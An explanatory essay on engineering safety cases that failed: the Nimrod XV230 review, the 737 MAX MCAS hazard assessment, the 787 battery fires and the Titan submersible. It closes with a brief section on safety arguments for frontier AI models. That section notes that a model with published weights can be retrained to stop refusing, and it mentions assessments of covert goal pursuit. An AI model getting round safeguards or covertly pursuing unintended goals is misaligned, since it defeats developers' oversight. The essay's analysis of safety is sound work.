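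The safety case was not yet finished, so the project team had time to reopen H73. The review calls the incident a missed "wake up call". According to Human Factors 101, those responsible treated such incidents as one-offs and did not consider what this one implied for the rest of the fleet or the safety case. The RAF replaced ducts and brought the cooling packs back into use in April 2005.

In *Coroner*, AVweb's report on the inquest, the father of one of the dead refers to a 2005 recommendation by BAE Systems to install fire detection on the aircraft. If he is right, the company that had left H73 open had by then recommended at least some protection against fire.

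### Haddon-Cave's list of shortcomings

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many other military safety cases. His 2017 speech repeats the review's list of twelve, which fall into five groups:

| Concerning | Shortcomings |
|---|---|
| The document | Excessive length; obscure language; as much attention to minor hazards as to catastrophic ones; cost out of proportion to the risks |
| The authors | Routine outsourcing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft; too little input from crews and maintenance staff |
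| The evidence | "Archaeology", or digging through design papers from decades ago; analysis of the aircraft as designed, ignoring its age |
| The purpose | Writing only to comply with the rules; arguing that the aircraft is safe instead of asking why it might not be |
| Checking and upkeep | Audits of the process instead of the content; documents that sit on a shelf once finished |

The list does not show how common each fault was, and several, such as excessive length and poor English, would not on their own make a safety case's conclusion wrong. The faults in the evidence are more serious for an old aircraft, because design papers from 1969 describe it with new seals and insulation and without in-flight refuelling. Maintenance records and the people at Kinloss could have supplied the missing information about its later condition and use.

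John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that the original designers should have written. They advised those responsible for old systems to concentrate on identifying hazards and finding inadequate controls. Haddon-Cave agreed. He also noted that the inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases. He still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly, though he wanted to rename them "Risk Cases".

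### Disputes about the cause and the blame

Andrew Walker, the coroner at the inquest, had judged the aircraft more harshly in May 2008. Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* quotes him as saying that it was "never airworthy from the first release to service in 1969". He called for the ministry to ground the whole fleet until the risks were "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). BBC News reported that the project team did not expect to achieve that until the end of 2008. According to DefenceTalk, the minister refused, saying that the aircraft was safe with the measures already taken.

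Haddon-Cave sided with the ministry on this point. In the summary that Parallel Project Training reproduces, he says Walker misunderstood ALARP and that Walker's finding about the source of the fuel did not fit the evidence. He also rejected Walker's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", because he blamed structure, culture and procedure more than indifference.

ALARP tests whether a further reduction in risk is worth its cost and difficulty. An operator can therefore keep flying until a planned improvement is complete, provided that the risk in the meantime is acceptable. But this defence requires a sound estimate of that risk, and the Nimrod's managers had just produced a very poor one. In March 2009 the ministry moved closer to Walker's position by accepting in court papers that XV230 had not been airworthy.

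Accounts also differ on when the management of airworthiness began to decline. Haddon-Cave traces the decline to the defence cuts and reorganisations that followed a government review in 1998. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an online critique, argues that it began with a policy of 1987–88. An earlier date would make the leadership of 1998 to 2006 less central to the explanation, and would mean that the RAF's system for assuring airworthiness was already weakening when British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment.

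## How did the 737 MAX assessment underrate a new flight-control function?

Boeing added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX. The record of earlier 737s, which the FAA first certified in 1967, did not cover this function. MCAS helped push two nearly new aircraft into dives in October 2018 and March 2019, and all 346 people aboard died. Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't and rated it "major", the second-lowest of four grades of severity.

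### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG). During early design, Boeing found that the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if it gets too high. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) says Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. Without it, the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling requirements.

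MCAS was software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated when the angle of attack passed a threshold, but only if the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. As delivered, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, at 0.27 degrees per second. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the angle of attack still appeared too high five seconds later, MCAS activated again.

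The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, but MCAS kept activating, more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

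A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the stabiliser moving by itself, turned off its motor with the cutout switches and adjusted it by hand for the rest of the flight. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the captain afterwards told the airline about the disagreeing instruments but not about the shaking column, the moving stabiliser or the use of the cutout switches. The airline's engineers therefore heard only about the milder symptoms of a precursor to the accident.

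On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS activated twice, and the crew then apparently switched off the stabiliser motor. But the stabiliser was still tilted nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. They could have turned the stabiliser back with a hand wheel, but this takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further the stabiliser is out of position. About half a minute before impact, the motor appears from the flight data to have been on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people aboard died.

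Maintenance and pilot training at both airlines also came into question. But both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Even if the airlines made mistakes, a safety assessment has to allow for the pilots and mechanics that an aircraft will actually have.

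### A change to an old aircraft

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 by amending the 737's existing certificate. Under its Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts the changes affect, meet the applicable requirements, but it does not have to reassess the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule.

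The rule did not require anyone to reassess the angle-of-attack sensors, because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them. But the sensors affected MCAS. A false reading, which on the NG produced misleading warnings and instrument readings, also moved the stabiliser on the MAX. The NG's service record could show how often the sensors failed but not what a failure would do to the new aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change".

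Boeing reused parts of the NG's safety analysis, and its assumptions about how crews would respond to a false reading, without properly checking that they still applied. It also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots. But some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the Ethiopian first officer had moved to the MAX without flying the NG first.

The FAA asked whether many small differences between the two models might together require more pilot training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering them together and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this position in January 2016.

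### The tanker's MCAS

MCAS had a predecessor too. Boeing had put an earlier version in the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner. Partly for this reason, Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new. But the two versions differed in ways that mattered a great deal, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as delivered |
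|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One |
| Movements per activation | One | Repeated while the reading stayed high |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited, so easier to counter | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement each time |
| How pilots could turn it off | Pull back on the control column | Follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

Each difference made a false activation on the MAX more likely or harder to handle, so even a perfect record for the tanker's MCAS would have been weak evidence that the airliner's was safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought Boeing should have presented MCAS to the FAA as a new function because of these differences.

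Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the novelty of MCAS. It wanted NG pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a worry that emphasising it as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". The staff agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser.

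Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly identified MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had provided information, but objected to how it was presented. The information was also scattered across several documents and went to separate groups within the FAA. The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on matters that needed special attention in the MAX's certification, but none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed a paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

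### Four seconds to respond

Boeing based its "major" rating on the assumptions that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, promptly trim away the extra force on the column, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. The NTSB notes that Boeing used these assumptions for all its models and that they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

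The guidance commonly allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and three to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move just over one degree in that time, and Boeing expected pilots to overcome that movement easily.

The four-second figure came from instructions for test flights. Test pilots know which failure is coming, so the FAA told them to wait before responding, to make the test more realistic. Manufacturers then treated the delay as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond to an unexpected failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the figure. Three seconds of it dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

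In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers wrote that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds but that a slow reaction could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and they repeated this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, although no rule specifically required it to. The programme's former chief engineer learned of the simulator result only in 2020, but said it was already clear that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene.

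The rating required almost all airline pilots to react fast enough, so one slow reaction was a good reason to test more pilots, even though it could not show how often they would be slow. Boeing could have put a range of airline crews in the simulator without warning them of the failure.

Pilots also knew too little about the system they were supposed to back up. In March 2016, Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, arguing that it operated only far outside normal flight. The Indonesian investigators pointed out that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of the speed trim system, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

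### Why one sensor seemed enough

Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single failure should be able to cause the loss of an aircraft. A "catastrophic" rating would therefore have pushed Boeing to use both sensors or add some other protection. With a "major" rating and a pilot as the backup, relying on one sensor appeared acceptable.

In December 2015, a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either accident.

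Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already classed this as catastrophic but extremely improbable. Boeing did not analyse a false reading from one sensor alone because it judged that case less severe, and it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. This was a serious mistake because one false reading is far more likely than two simultaneous sensor failures, and MCAS had made it almost as dangerous.

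The calculation for a more severe MCAS failure was also lenient. Boeing rated this failure "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than 10⁻⁷. The assessment multiplied the probability of the system failing by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system's own failure probability had to be no more than 10⁻⁴. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant to support a safety calculation.

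### More authority, without a new analysis

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

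The stabiliser had to move further because it has less effect at low airspeed. G-forces are also not especially high in a slow approach to a stall, so MCAS could no longer require a high g-force before activating. That requirement had been a partial check on the angle-of-attack sensor. Without it, one false reading from the sensor was enough to activate MCAS in an ordinary climb.

Boeing reconsidered the hazard rating, but pilots who assessed the stronger version in a simulator left it unchanged, according to the NTSB. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version of the software later than the one that covered only high speeds. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so adding low speeds could not increase the hazard. This might have been true of a single movement that the crew quickly corrected.

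The assessment was less plausible for repeated movements. Boeing considered several activations no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is what happened on Lion Air 610.

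Not everyone who needed to know about the change was aware of it, either. Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the manual about three hours after the programme's managers approved the redesign. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request did. In 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing had not told the FAA about the scope and possible safety effects of the changes to MCAS, as American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) reports.

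The FAA was poorly placed to find the problem itself. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept approval of the stabiliser safety analysis, but delegated that too in December.

### A simulator test without the alarms

To test how pilots would respond, Boeing moved the simulator's stabiliser at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the movement, regardless of the cause.

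This approach covers many causes in one test, but it leaves out the other effects of each cause. A false angle-of-attack reading also shakes the column and triggers warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. On both accident flights, the crews were dealing with these warnings before MCAS activated. Several checklists seemed to apply, and the pilots had no indication of which was most urgent. The Lion Air crew who landed safely worked through three checklists. They also should have received an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft.

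The argument was therefore flawed in its structure as well as in the number of seconds. Boeing accepted a single sensor because it expected pilots to deal with a false activation. But a failure of that sensor also set off alarms that made the problem hard for pilots to diagnose. The assessment treated the sensor and the pilots as separate layers of protection, although one fault could weaken both.

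### The FAA's estimate between the crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to recognise the effects of a false reading and to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. It did not mention MCAS. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated the risk of letting the MAX keep flying. It assumed that 1 in 100 pilots would fail to respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation. It predicted that if Boeing did not correct MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its 30-year life, even with the directive in force. Boeing was expected to have a correction ready by July 2019.

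That deadline helps to explain why the flights continued. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to about one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. A fleet of 400 flying for eight months accumulates only about 270 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the correction would have been roughly 3%. FAA officials also trusted the pilots. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system", but admitted not knowing the details of the estimate.

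The low figure depended on the assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to cope, which the little evidence available did not support. By then, two crews had encountered the failure in airline service, and one had lost the aircraft. If the assumption were right, the chance of at least one loss in two encounters would be about 2%. The record therefore suggested that the true failure rate might be much higher, although two cases are far too few to establish a rate and the directive should have improved crews' chances.

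FAA administrator Steve Dickson testified in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident when it made the estimate. He later said in written answers that the FAA did know after the accident that a faulty sensor had activated MCAS, and that it had already decided to require a design change. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes. The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

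The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that, if a fault has already destroyed an airliner, the FAA accept less risk while awaiting a correction, perhaps 10–25% of the normal limit. It also doubted that new instructions to pilots were enough. After a 2005 crash, the FAA had told 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector later saw a crew leave their masks off when it sounded.

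### Replies and reforms

Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had broken no certification rules, and an internal FAA review reached the same conclusion two months later. The committee thought the rules should change because an aircraft model that complied with them had crashed twice. Boeing did change its position on the manual, and one of its senior engineers told Congress in October 2019 that pilots wanted more information about MCAS and that the company would provide it.

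The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. Its review of the redesign, FAA (2022), lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as the first three safety issues. The corrected MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column. These changes make it much more like the tanker's version.

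The evidence about pilots remained disputed. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilot reaction times during the recertification.

In February 2021, the inspector general found that weak FAA guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The guidance did not properly cover adding new technology to existing models, AVweb reports. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and said it had made substantial progress on some, according to Aviación al Día's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021).

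Congress had already changed the law with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. It also tightened the FAA's control over the work it delegates. The act set a December 2022 deadline for certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system, but Congress then exempted the two remaining MAX models. In return, it required additional safety features across the MAX fleet, including a further check on the angle-of-attack reading.

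In 2024, the FAA issued a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and controlling hazards. The same year, it updated its main requirements for system safety assessments, using proposals an industry working group had made more than 20 years earlier. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed up this update, because the delay let manufacturers rely on what the team called "geriatric guidance".

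## How did safety arguments fail where the technology was new?

The lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 airliner and the carbon-fibre hull of the submersible Titan had hardly any record of use in those roles. The 787 went through full certification, with extra rules for the batteries and a numerical safety assessment, while Titan had almost no outside review. The two safety arguments still shared several faults.

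### Two battery failures in nine days

Each 787 has two large batteries of the same model. The main battery backs up the aircraft's electrical systems, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail. On 7 January 2013, the APU battery of a Japan Airlines 787 caught fire at the gate in Boston. The aircraft had flown only 169 hours. On 16 January, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed as the aircraft climbed through 32,000 feet. The crew landed at Takamatsu 20 minutes after the first warning, and four passengers were slightly injured on the evacuation slides. By then, the 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

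The battery consists of eight cells in a metal box. Inside each cell, a thin plastic separator keeps the positive and negative electrodes apart. If something pierces or melts the separator, current flows directly between the electrodes and heats the cell. The heat can set off chemical reactions that release more heat, a process called thermal runaway. The cell can then burst its vent and release smoke and flammable electrolyte. In both incidents, investigators concluded that thermal runaway probably began with a short circuit inside one cell and then spread to others.

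### Conditions that covered the hazard

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) set nine conditions for the batteries. The second required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The sixth required protection for the aircraft's structure and essential systems against heat from a short circuit in the battery or any of its cells.

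The wording therefore covered what happened in 2013. But the FAA did not recognise that a short circuit inside one cell could spread through the battery, so it did not ask Boeing to test for this. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) notes that the conditions were the same as those for the emergency-light batteries of the Airbus A380, although the batteries differed in layout and capacity.

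In 2008, an industry committee that included Boeing and the FAA finished a standard for aircraft lithium batteries. One of its tests overcharged cells to show the effects of thermal runaway, but the standard had no specific procedure for simulating an internal short circuit. The FAA did not apply the standard to the 787, partly because the special conditions were already in force, and it certified the aircraft in 2011.

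### How Boeing's assessment treated a short circuit

In its safety assessment, Boeing rated battery smoke without fire as "hazardous", with a permitted probability of less than 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and a battery fire as "catastrophic", with a limit of 10⁻⁹. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and it added several protections against overcharging.

The assessment also covered a short circuit inside a cell, but on the assumption that only that cell would vent and that there would be no fire. It included no explicit statement of this assumption and no reasons for it. Boeing therefore had no requirement for how the battery should perform with one cell in thermal runaway, and nobody planned a certification test for that condition. *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, says that Boeing's failure modes and effects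 analysis dealt inadequately with effects.

The evidence for the assumption was a test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries, drove a steel nail into one cell of a pre-production battery. That cell vented smoke, but its neighbours did not. Boeing, GS Yuasa and Thales, the French company responsible for the power system, said there had been other nail tests, but the NTSB had no documentation of them to review. After the FAA heard the result of the 2006 test at a briefing, the certification tests left out internal short circuits.

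The test battery was not connected to an electrical ground, as it would be in the aircraft, and GS Yuasa did not heat it to its maximum operating temperature of 70°C. Investigators later repeated the test under different conditions:

| Test | Battery grounded? | Temperature | Did the runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Not controlled | No |
| For the NTSB | Yes | 11–14°C | No |
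| For the NTSB | No | 70°C | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 30°C | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 70°C | Yes |

In these tests, heat or grounding could make the thermal runaway spread. When the battery is grounded, a swollen cell can touch its metal frame and send a large current through the box, which causes arcing. The original test had neither a high temperature nor a ground connection, so its conditions were among the least likely to reveal the problem.

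A single test would have been weak evidence even under the right conditions. If thermal runaway spreads half the time, one test has an even chance of not showing it. At 95% confidence, a single test in which it does not spread rules out only a probability of spreading above 95%.

### One venting in ten million hours

Boeing also estimated how often a cell would vent for any reason. GS Yuasa had no service data for the new cell, so it used the record of about 14,000 large industrial cells that it had made with a similar design and process, none of which had failed. It applied the zero-failure formula at 60% confidence and adjusted for the size of the cells. Boeing used the result to derive a rate of about one venting in ten million flight hours.

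At that rate, the expected number of ventings in 52,000 hours is

52,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0052.

If ventings occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of two or more is about half the square of the expected number, or one in 74,000. If the estimate applies to each of the aircraft's two batteries separately, the chance is about one in 19,000. Either way, the estimate was almost certainly wrong. The observed rate was one in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimate. Two events are too few to determine the true rate precisely, but even the lower bound at 95% confidence is nearly 70 times the estimate.

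The low confidence level explains little of this error. At 95% confidence, the same record would have given a rate about 3.3 times as high, and the chance of two ventings would still have been about 1 in 7,000. The error arose mainly because the industrial cells were a poor guide to how the new ones would behave in an aircraft.

GS Yuasa justified using them by arguing that a cell's failure rate depended more on its manufacture and mechanical design than on its chemistry. The NTSB accepted that the method was normal practice for components under similar stress, but found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell would be used. For example, only the aircraft cells would go through repeated changes in altitude. IEC 61508's proven-in-use route would have required such a comparison, although that standard did not apply here.

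Cold may have been another difference. Both aircraft were based in Japan, as was a third 787 whose battery vented in January 2014. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought low temperature might have contributed, but cautioned that three cases were too few to show this. If cold did contribute, a record from warmer places would be weak evidence that the battery was safe in a Tokyo winter.

### Warnings during development

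In November 2006, a development battery caught fire at Securaplane, the company designing the charger. Investigators suspected that one cell had short-circuited internally and that at least one other had then overcharged. GS Yuasa and Thales added a device to interrupt charging under abnormal conditions. In July 2009, a battery vented during a test of the aircraft's electrical system. The companies concluded that repeated deep discharge and fast charging had probably caused an internal short circuit, and they added protection against that.

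After each of these precursor events, the engineers dealt with the charging conditions that might have caused the short circuit, but did not reconsider what a short circuit could do. In the 2009 test, the runaway stayed in one cell, which seemed to support Boeing's assumption, but the NTSB objected that the test was not designed to examine whether runaway would spread.

Boeing employees acting for the FAA and the FAA's own engineers then reviewed the assessment several times without noticing the gap. The documents did not link each special condition to the relevant assumptions, requirements and tests, so reviewers could not easily see that the second condition had no test of thermal runaway. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it had followed called for extra caution in the analysis or design where data could not fully justify a critical assumption. Boeing could have complied by designing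 the battery's surroundings to withstand the failure of all eight cells.

### A repair without a known cause

After the FAA grounded the US fleet of 787s on 16 January 2013, Boeing improved the insulation between battery cells, put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure, and added a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The 787 returned to service that spring, although nobody had established what caused the short circuits in the batteries.

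Investigators still disagreed about the cause in late 2014. The NTSB had seen manufacturing problems at GS Yuasa that could lead to short circuits, including wrinkles in the electrodes and stray metal debris. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, replied that nobody had shown that the wrinkles caused harmful lithium deposits, and that nobody had found debris in the Boston battery. It wanted the report to state that the root cause was unknown.

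The safety argument for the redesigned battery did not depend on settling this. When a cell vented in a parked 787 at Narita in January 2014, the other seven cells kept working and the enclosure released the electrolyte outside the aircraft. The battery had failed again, but the aircraft contained the failure, although one success does not prove that the enclosure will always work. A joint FAA–Boeing team concluded that year that the 787 "was soundly designed".

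### Titan's case for diving without certification

The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. They included Stockton Rush, head of OceanGate, the American company that built and operated the submersible. The wreck lies 3,880 metres deep, where the pressure is nearly 380 times that at the surface. The people aboard sat in a thick carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium ring glued to each end and a titanium dome bolted to each ring.

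OceanGate did not have Titan certified by a classification society, an organisation that checks vessels against published technical rules. In 2019 it argued publicly that certifying an innovative design could take years and would slow innovation, and that most marine accidents came from operators' mistakes, which certification does not prevent. This was partly true, because rules based on metal hulls do not transfer directly to carbon fibre. But a new technology with no rules needs more examination, and procedures such as DNV's provide a way to do it. The record of operators' mistakes also came mostly from vessels with proven hulls, so it was poor evidence about the risk from an unproven one.

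OceanGate relied on its earlier dives too. The fatal dive was number 88 in its records. Even if all 87 earlier dives had been trouble-free descents to the Titanic in the same hull, the zero-failure formula would show only, at 95% confidence, that the chance of losing the vessel on any one dive was below about 1 in 30. The real record was much weaker. Many dives were shallower. The first full-size hull had delaminated (layers of its material had separated), and OceanGate built a second in 2020.

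The risk may also have grown from dive to dive, because pressure can damage a hull a little each time. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible Implosion and Loss of Life* (2026) includes a laboratory analysis of how damage accumulated in Titan's hull.

OceanGate tried to solve this problem by monitoring the hull with acoustic sensors, which picked up the sound of the material breaking, and strain gauges, which measured how the hull deformed. The company expected the system to warn the pilot of a failing hull early enough to return to the surface. This could work only if the hull produced warning signs well before it failed and someone knew which signals were dangerous. The best way to learn that would have been to monitor several full-size hulls until they failed. According to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), OceanGate had not tested Titan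 adequately and did not know how strong or durable its hull was.

### The bang after dive 80

In July 2022, people aboard the submersible Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced after dive 80. OceanGate attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its metal frame. Strain gauge readings could test this explanation, because a hull that had only shifted would probably still deform under pressure as it had before. But the readings changed on the dives that followed.

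The NTSB concluded that the hull had probably delaminated at the end of dive 80. A delaminated wall is weaker because its separated layers can bend independently and buckle more easily than a single thick wall. The hull suffered further damage from an unknown cause after dive 82, and part of it buckled on dive 88. According to PortNews's summary of the US Coast Guard's findings, OceanGate had also exposed Titan to the weather during off-season storage, which probably weakened it.

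The NTSB found that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately after dive 80, but the company's analysis of the monitoring data was flawed and it did not realise that the hull was damaged. The sensors had recorded useful evidence 11 months before the accident, but OceanGate had no reliable standard for judging it, and nobody outside the company had the authority to insist on an inspection.

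The U.S. Coast Guard's board of investigation called the deaths on the Titan submersible preventable and made 17 safety recommendations (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company's CEO* reports the board's finding that Rush ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations. PortNews adds that the company suppressed safety concerns. Rush was aboard for the last dive, which suggests that he trusted the hull, so bad faith alone does not explain the failure. The Canadian investigators also considered groupthink, confirmation bias and how power was distributed within the company.

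### What the regulator changed

Boeing made some of the same mistakes as OceanGate despite formal review. Neither company had adequately tested the failure that mattered most, and both relied on a record that was mostly about something else. Both received early warnings but accepted explanations that let them keep their main assumption.

Boeing's and OceanGate's monitoring systems had different weaknesses. The 787's battery measured temperature at only two of the metal bars connecting its cells, so it could miss overheating elsewhere. In a later test that simulated repeated APU starts, one cell's terminal reached 157°C, far above the battery's 70°C limit, and the monitoring system did not detect it. OceanGate's sensors recorded signs of damage, but the company misread them.

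Boeing's formal analysis also gave a battery failure rate that was far too low, which could mislead a reviewer. OceanGate had no comparable estimate. But because Boeing had recorded its calculation and the data behind it, investigators could find the error after the batteries failed.

Regulation made the most difference after the first failures. The FAA grounded the 787 within hours of the second incident and did not let it fly again until Boeing had added the enclosure. Nobody died, but that may have been partly luck, since the Boston battery caught fire on the ground. After dive 80, no authority examined Titan's data or stopped further dives. A regulator might also have misread the strain readings, but it could have required an inspection before the next dive.

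The NTSB recommended more outside expertise in both cases. In 2014 it asked the FAA to set up panels of independent experts, where practicable, to advise on certifying new technology from as early as possible in each programme. In 2025 it asked the Coast Guard to commission an expert study of crewed submersibles and base new regulations on the findings. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's board, wanted stronger oversight but also "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts", according to *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely "Preventable"* (2025).

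## What do safety arguments for frontier models rest on today?

People use a frontier model for whatever they like, so its developer can't list every use in advance and show that each is safe. Safety arguments for these models usually start from a severe harm, such as a major cyberattack, and give a reason why the model will not cause it or help someone else cause it. The usual reasons are that the model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model doesn't tend to behave that way.

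### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

The simplest safety argument is that a model is unable to cause the harm in question. A model that cannot find flaws in software can't exploit them, whatever its users want. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. But developers are always trying to make their models more capable, so an inability argument may not hold for long.

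If the model could do the harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the main options. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, and restrict who has access. Testing before release helps them decide which safeguards a model needs.

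Whether these safeguards work depends on how the model is released. Buhl and colleagues distinguish between letting people use a model only through the developer's interface and publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. An argument from safeguards can therefore be sound while access is limited to the interface but nearly worthless once the weights are published.

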